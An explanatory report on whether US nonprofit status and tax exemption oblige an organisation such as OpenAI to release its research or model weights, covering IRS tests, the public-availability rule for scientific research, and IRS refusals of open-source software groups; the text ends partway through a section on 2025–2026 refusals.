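# Does a nonprofit's legal status create duties to release its technology? US tax-exempt organisations and the case of OpenAI

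## Nonprofit status, tax exemption and what it means to release an AI model

A US nonprofit corporation is a company, typically without shareholders, formed under state law to serve a stated purpose instead of enriching those who run it. Congress exempts many nonprofits from federal income tax on work that serves charitable, scientific, educational or certain other purposes. Some nonprofits develop technology, and observers often infer from their legal status alone that they must publish their research, software or AI model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make a model work. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and developed the chatbot ChatGPT, is the best-known example.

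### Status, exemption and duty

Nonprofit status and tax exemption come from different bodies of law, though people often use "nonprofit" and "tax-exempt" interchangeably. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, explains in *Frequently asked questions about applying for tax exemption* that nonprofit status is a matter of state law and that incorporating as a nonprofit does not by itself bring exemption from federal income tax. States define nonprofits differently, so the class of nonprofits can be wider or narrower than the class of tax-exempt organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026). State rules generally prohibit a nonprofit corporation from handing its assets to the people who control it and require it to use them for its purpose.

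Federal tax exemption is a separate benefit with its own requirements, and the tax code lists more than thirty kinds of organisation that can qualify. A 501(c)(3) organisation works for charitable, scientific, educational or similar purposes and may do only limited lobbying. Its donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A 501(c)(4) organisation promotes social welfare, and its donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. The IRS confirms that it may make lobbying its primary activity.

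In this report, an organisation has a duty to release its technology when an identifiable person or official can get a court order for its release. A contract, a statute or a charitable trust (property that its holder must use for a stated charitable purpose) can create such a duty. Nonprofit status and tax exemption may both be relevant to whether a duty exists, but neither by itself gives a member of the public a claim to an organisation's source code.

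### The tests for exemption

To qualify under section 501(c)(3), an organisation has to pass one test on its documents and another on its conduct. A Treasury regulation sets out both tests, and Tax Notes reproduces its text in *Sec. 1.501(c)(3)-1*.

The organisational test requires an organisation's articles, its founding documents, to limit it to exempt purposes and not empower it to do much else. An organisation whose articles authorise it to run a manufacturing business fails, even if the same articles declare it charitable. Articles that are too broad fail the test even if the organisation has only ever pursued exempt purposes. The organisation must also dedicate its assets permanently to an exempt purpose. The IRS's *Organizational test* explains that, in practice, if the organisation dissolves, its assets must go to an exempt purpose or to a government for public use.

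Although the test is strict, it requires little detail. Articles stating that an organisation exists for charitable purposes are usually enough. A laboratory can therefore pass even if its purpose clause (the passage in its founding certificate that states what it exists to do) does not mention publishing, code or models.

The operational test concerns what the organisation does. The statute uses the word "exclusively", but the regulation requires only that the organisation engage primarily in activities that accomplish its exempt purpose, with no more than an insubstantial part of its activity going elsewhere. There is no fixed threshold for what counts as substantial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026); it depends on the facts of each case. A 501(c)(3) organisation may run a business, even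 as a substantial part of its activities, if the business furthers the exempt purpose and the organisation does not exist primarily to carry on an unrelated business. Whether selling access to an AI model meets these conditions depends on why and how the organisation does it.

An organisation can fail either test by breaking the ban on private benefit, which requires it to serve a public interest rather than the interests of particular people. The ban is strictest for insiders, meaning people with control or influence over the organisation, such as directors. They may not take any share of its net earnings, a rule known as the ban on private inurement. They may receive reasonable pay, but unreasonable pay is a common violation. Other private parties may benefit, but only if their gain is incidental compared with the public good the organisation does.

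In one of the regulation's examples, an art museum exhibits promising local artists, sells their work and gives them 90 per cent of the price. The museum does not qualify for exemption, even though it promotes the arts and its trustees have no connection with the artists. In another example, closer to the case of a technology company, an educational body gives seminars on a programme that its president developed. A for-profit company owned by the president holds all rights to the programme and licenses it to the body for a royalty. The company also sets the tuition fees and takes over any new course materials if the licence ends. The body does not qualify either, even if the royalty is reasonable, because it operates for the benefit of the president and the company. Public access to the course materials plays no part in the reasoning.

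### A condition of exemption is not a duty

An organisation must meet both tests and obey the ban on private benefit to keep its tax exemption. In *Regan v. Taxation with Representation of Washington* (1983), a case about the limits on lobbying by 501(c)(3) organisations, the Supreme Court described exemption as a subsidy that Congress chooses to give and can attach terms to, much as it can with a cash grant. Consistent with that view, the penalty for breaking the terms is the loss of tax benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service, an organisation whose exemption is revoked becomes liable for federal income tax, and if its donors could deduct their gifts before, they no longer can. The organisation keeps its patents, code and model weights.

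The tax code also provides penalties short of revocation, but they do not lead to publication either. Suppose the founder of a charitable laboratory, one that counts as a public charity because it draws on broad public support, buys its best model for a tenth of its value. According to the Congressional Research Service, an insider in that position owes a tax of 25 per cent of the excess benefit, and a further 200 per cent if the transaction is not corrected in time. A manager who knowingly took part can owe 10 per cent, up to $20,000 per transaction. The founder therefore has a strong reason to return the excess benefit to the laboratory, and the IRS may also have grounds to revoke the laboratory's exemption, but nobody outside the laboratory gains a right to the model.

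Outsiders have little influence over how the IRS treats a nonprofit. Anyone can file a complaint with the agency, but confidentiality rules prevent it from revealing whether it followed up. Since a 1976 Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff who challenges the IRS's treatment of another organisation has had to show a direct personal injury that a favourable ruling would probably redress. A federal appeals court concluded in 1989 that a third party would very rarely be able to show this.

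Conditions of exemption can still matter a great deal in practice. A laboratory that depends on donations may well publish more than it would like so that its donors keep their deductions. But this is pressure rather than a legal duty to publish, and the IRS has discretion over whether to act. An organisation willing to pay the tax can avoid that pressure, though it must still meet any state law requirements on its assets.

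### What "release" can mean

Even a clear duty to release a model would not settle what the organisation has to hand over. A developer can separately publish a description of the method, the code, the trained weights, and the training data. Permission to use them is a separate question. The table lists the possible meanings of "release", roughly from narrowest to broadest.

| Kind of release | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps |
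|---|---|---|
| Paper | A description of the method and results | Everything needed to run the model |
| Paid access | Use of a model running on computers the developer controls | Code, weights and data, and the power to raise prices or cut users off |
| Licence | Legal permission to use a patent, copyrighted work or process on stated terms | Ownership, and any use the licence does not cover |
| Source code | Programs that define, train or run the model | The weights, and with them the trained model |
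| Weights (an open-weight release) | The trained model, to run and modify on their own machines | Training code and data |
| Weights with training code and data | The means to study how the model came about and, with enough computing power, to build it again | Mainly the know-how of its staff |

The order is only rough because a licence grants permission, which is separate from having a copy. A developer might license its weights privately to one company, which gives that company more than published source code would and gives everyone else nothing. If a developer posts code online without a licence, anyone can read it, but copyright still restricts copying it. A developer can also end paid access by shutting down the service, but it cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

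A release that satisfies one rule may not satisfy another. Under the regulation in Tax Notes, research carried on to obtain scientific information counts as serving the public interest if the information is published in a treatise, a thesis, a trade publication or any other form available to interested readers, so a paper would be enough. The public-availability rule, by contrast, covers the patents, copyrights, processes and formulae that a scientific organisation keeps, and a developer can publish a paper without making any of those available to the public.

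Private promises can be ambiguous in the same way. A grant agreement that required "open source code" might let the developer withhold the weights, and a subscription service might satisfy a pledge of "access for everyone". Anyone who argues that an organisation owes the public its model has to first specify what it owes, such as the code, the weights or access to the model.

### OpenAI in outline

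Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, a capped-profit company that limited investors' returns to a set multiple of their investment. In October 2025 that arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the company. Musk sued over the move to a for-profit structure. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late and did not decide the merits (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to DW.

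### The questions to answer, in order

Once the claim names a particular kind of release, six questions decide whether a particular organisation owes it.

1. **Which tax rule applies?** A scientific organisation under 501(c)(3) faces the public-availability rule, while a body exempt on other grounds may not. The founding articles and the application for exemption, which the public can inspect, are the place to look.
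2. **What do the founding documents promise?** The text that counts is the certificate on file with the state, together with any amendments, and state law governs how to read it. An interview or a launch announcement is evidence of a different kind.
3. **Which entity owns the technology?** A nonprofit cannot publish what belongs to someone else, and a for-profit subsidiary does not acquire its parent's tax status. Ownership depends on contracts, assignments and licences.
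4. **Who can enforce anything?** The candidates are the IRS, state attorneys general, donors and members of the public, and their powers differ widely.
5. **Does the mission call for release?** Where the documents state only a broad aim, such as benefiting the public, somebody has to judge whether publishing a given model would advance it or set it back.
6. **Does any other law, grant or licence require disclosure?** Obligations of this sort can bind a for-profit company just as they bind a charity.

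State law ties a nonprofit's assets to its purpose and prevents the people in charge from taking them. But the corporation still owns those assets, and it may charge for them or refuse to share them where that serves the purpose. A charitable hospital, for example, does not have to let passers-by use its scanners. Even when a 501(c)(3) organisation dissolves, its property goes to another exempt purpose or to a government, and members of the public cannot claim it for themselves. The familiar argument that "it is a nonprofit, so its work belongs to the public" therefore has a true starting point, but it is based only on the corporate form, without specifying a rule or promise, who owns the work, or who is entitled to complain. It also leaves unclear whether "its work" means a paper or the weights.

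## The rule that scientific research organisations make their results available

The condition of exemption closest to a duty to publish applies to scientific organisations. This public-availability rule is in the U.S. Treasury regulation that contains the organisational and operational tests, at 1.501(c)(3)-1(d)(5)(iv)(b). An organisation does not qualify as scientific if it keeps more than an insubstantial portion of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae that its research produces and does not make them available to the public.

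The rule could apply to OpenAI's nonprofit. In a registration filed in California, OpenAI (2017) called itself a "scientific research organization". According to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI used wording similar to the regulation's in its 2016 application to the IRS, where it said it intended to make its research available "on a nondiscriminatory basis". It also intended to keep any intellectual property it developed, which is relevant because the rule concerns what an organisation keeps.

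### What counts as scientific research

*Intellectual Property*, a 1999 training text for IRS staff by Darling and Friedlander, reprints a 1986 article that breaks the definition into three requirements: the activity must be scientific, it must be research, and it must be in the public interest.

The regulation does not define science, but it treats basic and applied research alike. In *Midwest Research Institute v. United States*, a dispute over a contract laboratory in Kansas City, federal judge Sachs (1983) wrote that a project would appear to be scientific research if it uses professional skill to solve a problem "through a search for a demonstrable truth". Developing a new kind of AI model would probably meet this definition, since researchers run experiments to find out which designs and training data work.

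The regulation excludes work that businesses ordinarily do as part of their commercial operations, such as routine product testing or designing equipment. The IRS applied this exclusion strictly in *Rev. Rul. 65-1* (1965), an early revenue ruling (a published decision on how the law applies to a set of facts). The ruling concerned a foundation that paid for the development of labour-saving farm machines. When a machine worked, the foundation sought a patent, licensed a manufacturer to build it and spent the royalties on more machines. The IRS refused exemption because it regarded designing the machines as incident to a commercial operation. It also reasoned that restrictive patent licences would benefit the chosen manufacturers, and that any benefit to the public, such as cheaper crops, would be indirect.

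Publishing the results does not qualify work of this kind for exemption. The 1986 article describes another ruling, in which the IRS refused exemption to an organisation that tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies, even though the results were available for publication in journals.

The courts have been more generous than the IRS. Judge Sachs limited the exclusion of testing to repetitive work that checks whether an item meets its specifications. He treated developing prototypes, such as a machine for taking buns out of their pans, as research. He observed that a literal reading of the exclusion would cover work that anyone would call scientific, since some large company's research department could conceivably do any research that helps industry. The 1986 article conceded that this court would probably have disagreed with the IRS about the farm machines.

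The exclusion is more of a problem for an AI developer's products than for its experiments. Midwest Research Institute had developed a solid lubricant for the space programme. It later applied the lubricant to other companies' parts for a fee, and it also rented out time on its IBM 360 computer. Sachs found the income from both services taxable, because the customers were not paying for research and the institute offered no evidence that the services contributed to its other research. Sachs contrasted the lubrication service with an earlier case, in which a foundation sold cones for measuring heat in kilns in order to advance ceramics, and a court accepted the sales as related to its purpose. Paid access to a trained model looks similar to the institute's services, since the customer pays to use a finished invention on the developer's computers. The developer could reply that it learns from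 its users how to improve the next model, but it would need evidence, as in the ceramics case, that its sales advance its research.

### Three ways to serve the public

Scientific research also has to be in the public interest, and under the U.S. Treasury regulation it qualifies in any of three ways:

- **Open results.** The organisation makes the results, including any patents, copyrights, processes or formulae, available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis.
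- **Government work.** It does the research for the federal government, a state or a local government.
- **Public benefit.** It directs the research toward benefiting the public. The regulation has four examples: research to aid the education of university students, research to obtain scientific information that is then published, research to find a cure for a disease, and research to attract or keep industry in a particular area.

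The IRS approved tax exemption for two organisations that shared their research openly. In *Rev. Rul. 69-526* (1969), a group of heart specialists studied patients regardless of their ability to pay and published both the results and the treatments they developed, in journals, lectures and film strips. The IRS did not count the doctors' gain in prestige as a private interest. In *Rev. Rul. 71-506* (1971), a society of heating and air-conditioning engineers ran its own laboratory, made all its data freely available and had no financial interest in the data. These rulings establish that full openness is enough for exemption, but not that it is necessary.

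The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) concerns an exempt laboratory whose private sponsors paid for research and received all the patent rights. The IRS decided that this research was in the public interest, even though the sponsor owned the patents, if the laboratory published its results during the project or within a reasonably short time after finishing. The laboratory could delay publication only to give the sponsor a reasonable opportunity to secure its patents. If it agreed to keep some results secret for the sponsor's business reasons, or to hold them back while the sponsor put off applying for a patent, the IRS decided that the project was not in the public interest and treated it as an unrelated business.

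The ruling sets no fixed deadline, but publication has to come as promptly after the research ends as is reasonably possible without endangering the sponsor's patents or copyrights. The sponsor has to be reasonably diligent in securing them. The IRS noted that an inventor could lose the right to a patent by publishing more than twelve months before applying, so a sponsor had some time to file even after publication. The publication has to disclose more than the patent does and include substantially all the information about the results that would be useful to interested members of the public. An AI laboratory that released only test scores and a general description of its model would have difficulty meeting that standard.

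The IRS was considering delay for business reasons, and the ruling does not address delay for safety. In *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, the tax scholar Darryll Jones (2026) compares OpenAI to a charity that seeks a cure for a fatal disease but holds it back until it is sure it is not releasing a fatal virus instead. Jones considers it obviously good for the public to make technology freely available, but only once it is proven safe. On that reasoning, a laboratory could defend a delay for safety testing more easily than one that protects a sponsor's profits. Withholding a model permanently while selling access to it would be harder to defend.

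A laboratory can avoid the publication test if its research fits one of the regulation's other examples of public benefit, as Midwest Research Institute's did. The IRS had taxed some 1,218 of the institute's projects from 1962 to 1970, apparently nearly all its work for non-governmental sponsors, and the institute sued to recover $461,958. Its contracts made the project reports the sponsors' property. The government argued that the results should be generally available to the businesses they affected. Judge Sachs disagreed, reasoning that the regulation would not need a separate example for research to encourage local industry if that research had to be published. He also accepted testimony that a region's economy grows when companies apply research rather than when a laboratory publishes it. The institute won on everything except the lubrication and computer services, and an appeals court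 affirmed the decision in 1984.

The 1986 IRS article agreed that only one of the four examples requires publication, so a laboratory seeking a cure for a disease would not have to publish its results. It objected that the court had not examined how each project helped the Midwest.

An AI laboratory that builds models to find cancer treatments could therefore rely on the disease example without publishing. A developer of general-purpose models would find it harder to justify not publishing. The four examples are not exhaustive, but according to the 1986 article, the benefits of research outside them will generally be "too ill-defined, remote, or conjectural". That objection could apply to a claim that a secret model will one day benefit humanity.

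### What an organisation has to make available

An organisation can do research in the public interest and still breach the public-availability rule, which concerns the rights and methods it keeps rather than the knowledge it publishes. A laboratory might publish papers about an invention, patent it and refuse to license the patent to anyone. The papers would satisfy the publication test, but the laboratory would not qualify as scientific if the patent were more than an insubstantial portion of the patents, copyrights, processes and formulae that its research had produced.

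The rule covers only what the organisation owns or controls, directly or indirectly. Under the U.S. Treasury regulation, research directed toward benefiting the public still qualifies even if a sponsor has the right to own the resulting patents. Darling and Friedlander's reprinted article contrasts that permission with the limit on what the organisation keeps. A laboratory that gives every patent to its sponsors and publishes its findings may therefore be safer than one that keeps its patents and shares them with nobody. *Midwest Research* did not test the rule, because the dispute was over tax on the institute's income and neither side challenged its exemption. The word "indirectly" may also cover inventions that a nonprofit holds through another company, so it is important to establish which entity owns them.

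The regulation does not define "nondiscriminatory basis". The phrase most naturally means that anyone can obtain the patent or process on the same terms, though not necessarily for free. The tax code excludes royalties from the tax on unrelated business income, and the 1986 article assumed that an exempt organisation could keep patents and license them without necessarily losing its exemption. A laboratory could probably charge a standard fee. It would have more trouble defending a price that only one company could pay, or a licence that shut out that company's competitors.

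A patent, copyright, process or formula still counts as available to the public when only one person may use it, if an exclusive licence is the only practicable way to use it for the public's benefit. The research must also be government work or directed toward benefiting the public. The 1986 article suggested the example of a drug with so few customers that no manufacturer would pay to set up production if a competitor could then take some of them. In a hypothetical case from the 1999 text, a university research institute licenses a cancer test to a single company. Darling and Friedlander concluded that the company would receive an impermissible private benefit unless the exclusive licence was the only practical way to exploit the patent.

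AI models do not fit this exception easily, because copying weights costs very little and several companies can run the same model at once. A developer would have to show why only one licensee could bring the model to the public. It might argue that only one company had enough computing power, or that only one could protect the weights from theft. Either argument would depend on the facts at the time the developer granted the licence. Wanting to raise more money from an investor would not be enough.

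There is little case law on this rule. The 1986 article found no decided cases on organisations that keep their patents from the public, and no precedents on the exception for exclusive licences. In guidelines archived in 2008, the IRS nonetheless told its examiners to check a scientific organisation's minutes and agreements for patents, copyrights, processes or formulae that it was keeping from the public.

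### Whether the rule covers model weights

The rule lists four things: patents, copyrights, processes and formulae. Model weights do not clearly belong to any of them.

Copyright protection for a model's weights is doubtful because training produces them automatically. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) concludes that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright because no human authored them, and unlikely to be patentable because they are bare numbers. In a case about an AI-generated image, a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, according to Penn Libraries. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 2026, according to the law firm Finnegan. But Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* points out that copyright can protect compiled software, which is also numerical and unreadable to humans. Copyright generally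 protects the code that trains or runs a model, because people write it.

"Formula" describes a model's weights better than "process", which is a closer fit for the training method. Mathematically, a trained model is a very long formula, and the weights are the numbers in it. The rule lists processes and formulae separately from patents and copyrights, which suggests that it covers valuable secrets as well as formal legal rights, although someone defending secrecy could answer that the drafters, writing around 1960, probably had chemical recipes in mind. A developer that protects its weights as a trade secret would find it awkward to argue that they are not the kind of thing the rule covers.

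Weights are most naturally a "result" of research. The open-results provision covers results "including" the four listed things, while the public-availability rule covers only those four. A developer could argue that the drafters chose the narrower list deliberately, so that a laboratory may publish its findings, license its patents and keep its weights private. A critic could reply that the rule would have little point if it did not cover the most valuable product of the research merely because no human wrote the numbers. The critic's reading fits the rule's purpose better, although the developer's is closer to its wording. The rulings discussed here do not settle the matter.

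Even if weights are covered, an organisation may withhold an insubstantial portion of its work, and the regulation provides no method for measuring that portion. Suppose a laboratory releases the code from a hundred small projects and keeps one large model secret. It has withheld about one per cent of its projects, but perhaps nearly all of their value. Value seems the more sensible measure, since counting projects would let a laboratory keep its most valuable work secret by releasing enough trivial work.

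The form of release matters as well. The table compares how four common forms would probably fare.

| Form of release | Publication test | Public-availability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Enough, if it is prompt and includes substantially all the useful information about the results | Describes a process, but gives no permission to use a patent or copyrighted code |
| Licence on the same terms for everyone | Not enough without a published account of the research | Probably enough for whatever it covers, even for a fee |
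| Paid access | Not enough, because users see the model's output and not the research findings | Doubtful |
| Open weights | Probably incomplete without an account of the research | Enough for the weights, but the code and training method are separate |

Paid access to a model probably does not satisfy the rule, because the rule requires the organisation to make the process or formula itself available. A developer could cite the exception for exclusive licences, which allows an organisation to license a drug patent, for example, to a single company. Patients then benefit from the drug without being able to use the patent, much as a chatbot's users benefit from a model without obtaining its weights. But the exception applies only where no other arrangement would be a practicable way to benefit the public. A developer that could publish its weights, or license them to several companies, would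 not meet that condition merely because selling access was more profitable.

### Claiming a charitable or educational purpose instead

An organisation that breaks the rule fails to qualify "as a scientific organization", but the regulation's wording leaves open whether it could qualify as something else. An organisation needs only one exempt purpose to qualify, and that purpose can differ from the one in its application. The U.S. Treasury definition of "charitable" includes the advancement of science. A laboratory that keeps its models secret might therefore try to claim exemption as a charity or an educational body.

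The IRS rejected the premise of this argument in 1971, when it approved the heating engineers' society and stated that "scientific" and "educational" do not have a separate meaning from "charitable", because all three terms come from the common law of charities. On that view, the same standard applies whichever label an organisation uses. The agency had likewise refused the farm-machinery foundation exemption for any 501(c)(3) purpose. A laboratory could reply that the Treasury applied the public-availability rule only to scientific organisations and that a revenue ruling cannot extend a regulation. Sachs noted in *Midwest Research* that revenue rulings are entitled to "some weight", so a court could decide the question for itself.

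The argument has often failed when the underlying activity is commercial. The 1986 article describes the Washington Research Foundation, which planned to patent and license the University of Washington's inventions and give the surplus royalties to the university for further research. The foundation claimed to be educational and to promote science, and it planned a newsletter, seminars and free information for the public. In 1985 the Tax Court acknowledged that some of this work advanced education but found an overriding commercial purpose and denied the exemption. The IRS reached a similar conclusion about a research-software group in *Determination Letter 202129017* (2021), even after the group had expanded its planned educational work.

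An organisation has a better chance of keeping its results secret without losing its exemption if its main activity is not research. Under the regulation, a university or hospital can do research that does not further an exempt purpose, as long as such research is not its primary purpose. A university with thousands of students could probably keep one model secret with little risk to its exemption. To count as educational, an organisation has to instruct individuals or the public, and a laboratory that spends nearly all its money on training models would not qualify by adding a few free courses.

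### What secrecy costs

If an organisation runs a secret project and stays exempt, the usual consequence is that it pays the tax on unrelated business income. This tax applies to income from a business that an exempt organisation regularly carries on and that is not substantially related to its exempt purpose. Congress introduced it in 1950, when the most notorious example of such a business was a spaghetti factory run by New York University, as Sachs recounts. Under the U.S. Code (2023), the tax works like the ordinary corporate income tax, which has a rate of 21 per cent.

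Under *Internal Revenue Code § 512*, an exempt organisation owes no tax on income from research for federal, state or local government (section 512(b)(7)). A college, university or hospital owes no tax on income from research for anyone (section 512(b)(8)).

Section 512(b)(9) lets an organisation exclude from tax all its income from research for any person, if it operates primarily to carry on fundamental research with results "freely available to the general public". Research done mainly for commercial or industrial use does not count as fundamental, but the exclusion still covers income from applied research, as the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 54-73* (1954) confirmed under an earlier version of the provision. Because only the organisation's main work has to be open, a laboratory that mostly publishes basic research could do a secret project for a company and pay no tax on the income. A 2025 House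 proposal would have narrowed the exclusion to income from fundamental research that was itself freely available, as RSM's *Chairman's mark contains exempt organization tax proposals* (2025) reported.

A 501(c)(3) laboratory that qualifies for none of these exclusions might earn $10 million in one year from companies for research that it agrees to keep secret, and spend $7 million on the projects. It would owe 21 per cent of the $3 million surplus, or $630,000 (less $210 because of a standard deduction of $1,000). It would keep the remaining $2.37 million and its tax exemption without releasing the research.

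An organisation can avoid even that tax if it is paid in royalties, which are generally excluded from unrelated business income. In one case from the 1986 article, an exempt laboratory developed an attachment for a company's medical diagnostic machine and never published the results. The IRS decided the work was an unrelated business. But the company had paid the laboratory 5 per cent of the attachment's net sales, which counted as a royalty, so the laboratory owed no tax on the payments.

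Losing the exemption is more serious. Darling and Friedlander warned that an organisation could risk its exemption if it spent a substantial part of its money, time and effort on commercial projects outside the public interest. They suggested that it might move those projects into a for-profit subsidiary. Suppose the laboratory in the example also makes a $5 million surplus on research it publishes. While exempt, it pays tax only on the $3 million from secret projects. If the IRS revoked its exemption and the whole $8 million became taxable, it would owe $1.68 million, and its donors could no longer deduct their gifts.

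The IRS would not order the laboratory to publish anything in either case. The laboratory could keep its results secret and pay the $630,000 each year, or continue as a taxable nonprofit after losing its exemption. Either tax bill might persuade a small laboratory to publish, but the owner of a model worth billions of dollars could easily gain more from keeping the weights secret than it would lose in tax.

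## How the IRS treats organisations that give software away

A laboratory can sometimes keep its research secret without losing its tax exemption, and publishing everything does not guarantee exemption. Since about 2010 the IRS has repeatedly refused exemption under section 501(c)(3) to groups that write open-source software, which anyone may run, study, change and share under its licence. Giving a product away does not by itself make it charitable, though people often assume it does.

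### From easy approval to close scrutiny

The IRS used to be more welcoming to open-source groups. The tax lawyer Gniady writes in *IRS Continues to Close Open-Source Software Out of Tax-Exempt Universe* that the IRS approved several of them in the 1990s, when open source was new. In 2003 it recognised the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, as a 501(c)(3) organisation that developed free internet applications.

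That changed in 2010, according to Williamson's *FOSS Nonprofits*, a history published by the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source licensing. IRS managers began circulating a "be on the lookout" list of applicants for examiners to flag. The entry for open-source software described the members as "usually the for-profit business or for-profit technicians of the software". Examiners asked applicants about commercial uses of their programs and whether they would change their licences to forbid for-profit use. The average wait for a decision rose from about nine months to perhaps two or three years. The OSET Institute, which makes voting software, waited seven years and spent more than $100,000 on legal fees before the IRS approved it.

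The best-known refusal was that of the Yorba Foundation, a San Francisco nonprofit that made photo, audio and video tools for the Linux operating system. The IRS (2014) denied it tax-exempt status in May 2014. Associations Now's *Open-Source Projects Failing To Pass IRS Nonprofit Muster* reported that Yorba had waited four and a half years for the decision. The IRS has reused much of the reasoning in its rejection letter ever since.

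Williamson found a rough pattern in the IRS's decisions from 2010 to 2014. The IRS tended to approve groups whose software served a traditionally charitable or educational purpose, such as keeping medical records in developing countries or coordinating disaster relief, and to refuse makers of general-purpose software, such as web conferencing. The distinction was not always clear. The IRS approved the Apereo Foundation, which supported a calendar system that businesses could use as easily as the conferencing software. The main difference was that Apereo aimed its work at educational institutions.

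The lookout list also named conservative "tea party" groups, and it caused a national scandal in 2013. The IRS abolished the list and reorganised its reviews. The Software Freedom Law Center, which had represented Yorba, later told free-software projects to expect "fast, favorable review". But the IRS has published further refusals in most years since 2021.

### The refusal of an anti-censorship tool

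One of the most detailed recent refusals of tax exemption is letter 202550032, which the IRS released on 12 December 2025, according to Ezel's *Determination Letter 202550032*, a page from a tax-research service. The applicant, whose name the IRS removed, was writing a desktop program to help people set up and share proxy servers, which relay internet traffic around government censorship. It expected most users to live in heavily censored countries. It also studied new blocking techniques, published guides and ran support forums, all without charge.

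The IRS (2025) refused the group tax exemption because a substantial part of its work was writing open-source software, which the IRS did not consider an exempt purpose. It objected mainly to the licence, which let anyone in the world use the program for business, recreation, lobbying or election campaigns. Companies would also benefit, because they would otherwise have to write or buy such a program. The IRS relied on *Better Business Bureau v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1945 that a single substantial non-exempt purpose rules out exemption, however many good purposes the organisation also has.

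The comparison with the 1945 case is weaker than it looks. The Supreme Court found an underlying commercial motive in the trade association itself. The IRS did not find such a motive in the anti-censorship group, but inferred a non-exempt purpose from what the licence allowed other people to do. It then considered and rejected four exempt purposes that might have covered the software.

### Scientific purpose

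The IRS applied the exclusion for ordinary commercial work. It compared the group with the farm-machinery foundation and the drug-testing organisation that it had denied exemption in the 1960s. It described the group's work as the routine design, testing and distribution that a software company does to stay competitive, and decided that publishing the source code did not change this.

In the Yorba letter, the IRS distinguished product development from research. Yorba was developing software "far beyond the point where research principles, if any, are established", and it tested for programming errors instead of checking hypotheses. It published no research findings, and the IRS likened its publication of code and manuals to releasing a commercial product. The IRS (2023) later refused tax-exempt status to a group that funded software for smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements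 automatically), calling such work "science for the sake of business", a phrase from a 1950 case about oil refining.

The reasoning fits Yorba better than the anti-censorship group, which had told the IRS that it did empirical research on how censorship works. The IRS did not assess that research separately from the group's software. Measuring how a government blocks traffic is much closer to Judge Sachs's idea of research in *Midwest Research* than fixing a photo organiser is. The group might still have lost, because its software was itself a substantial activity, but an applicant that mainly did such studies would have had a much stronger case.

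### Charitable purpose

Although the IRS accepts that the public is a large and open-ended group, it requires a charitable organisation to serve people who share a charitable characteristic, such as poverty or distress. People living under heavy censorship might well qualify, but the IRS objected that the organisation did not limit its software to them.

Yorba argued that its free tools gave poor people an alternative to programs costing as much as $1,000, but it knew only how many times people had downloaded them. The IRS replied that Yorba could not show that any of its users were poor. It also rejected Yorba's claim that the tools promoted the arts, comparing them to paint, brushes and canvases that anyone might use for any purpose.

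The legal definition of "charitable" covers more than helping the needy. The IRS's summary of it in the Yorba letter includes advancing education or science, and promoting social welfare by defending human and civil rights secured by law. Its summary in the anti-censorship letter omits both, although they were the parts most useful to the applicant. The group would still have had to show that rights "secured by law" include those of people whose own governments censor them. The IRS's insistence on a charitable class is also hard to reconcile with its 1971 approval of the heating engineers' society, whose freely available data any manufacturer could use.

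### Public works

Building or maintaining public works is also charitable, and in 1970 the IRS approved an organisation that looked after a public lake. Open-source developers have argued that they build the digital equivalent. The IRS answered that software is intangible and depends on private servers, and that governments do not ordinarily provide it at public expense. It also said that anyone can take the code for private purposes, and that the group had kept its copyrights, whereas a public work must be entirely publicly owned. In the Yorba letter, the IRS traced its definition to an English statute of 1601, which listed bridges, ports and highways, and doubted that the whole world could count as the "community" a public work has to serve.

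The objection about private use is the weakest of these, because lorries also carry private goods over public bridges. The ownership requirement is difficult for developers who use licences such as the GNU General Public License. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, and a developer can enforce that condition only by keeping the copyright.

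The tax attorney Andrew Leahey challenged the objection to intangible goods in Bloomberg Tax's *Open-Source Coders Who Benefit the Public Should Be Tax-Exempt* (2025). He pointed to an organisation the IRS approved in 1986, which bought historic buildings, attached legal restrictions on altering them, and resold them. Leahey argued that its real output was paperwork. The IRS could reply that the paperwork protected particular buildings, and that it approved the organisation for preserving them, not for building a public work.

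Leahey also observed that NASA, the Department of Defense and the IRS itself rely on open-source code. Their reliance shows that the code is useful to governments, but a public work is something governments ordinarily pay to provide. The IRS has the stronger argument on this point, at least for most software.

### Educational purpose

An educational organisation has to instruct people. The IRS acknowledged that some of the anti-censorship group's activities had educational aspects, but the group mainly developed and distributed software. The IRS contrasted it with organisations that ran sports clinics for children or taught a method of childbirth.

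Yorba had claimed that open-source software is educational in itself, because anyone can study the code. The IRS considered this learning incidental, since developers publish source code so that others can modify it and turn it into a working program. It compared Yorba to a flying club that provided aeroplanes without classes. Ryan Paul, a writer at the technology site Ars Technica, disagreed, and Associations Now quoted him as saying that open-source software had made his career in journalism and software development possible. But the IRS looks at how much teaching an organisation does, and Yorba spent 90 per cent of its effort on writing software.

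The argument would be even weaker for model weights, because nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. Researchers can study a model by running experiments on it, but an organisation that only posts the weights leaves all the teaching to others.

### The refusals of July 2025 and February 2026

Two other refusals rest on the same view of open licences, but each applicant also had a separate problem. The letter released in July 2025, which Ezel's *Determination Letter 202530014* reproduces, concerned a group that planned to set standards for open-source projects, run workshops and write software. The software was intended mainly for schools, nonprofits and public bodies, but anyone could use it. The IRS conceded that some of the group's activities might be educational or charitable, but decided that providing software for anyone to use for any purpose was a substantial non-exempt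 purpose. It also treated the group's plan to pay its founder's company to service the software as private inurement, which would have been enough by itself to defeat the application.

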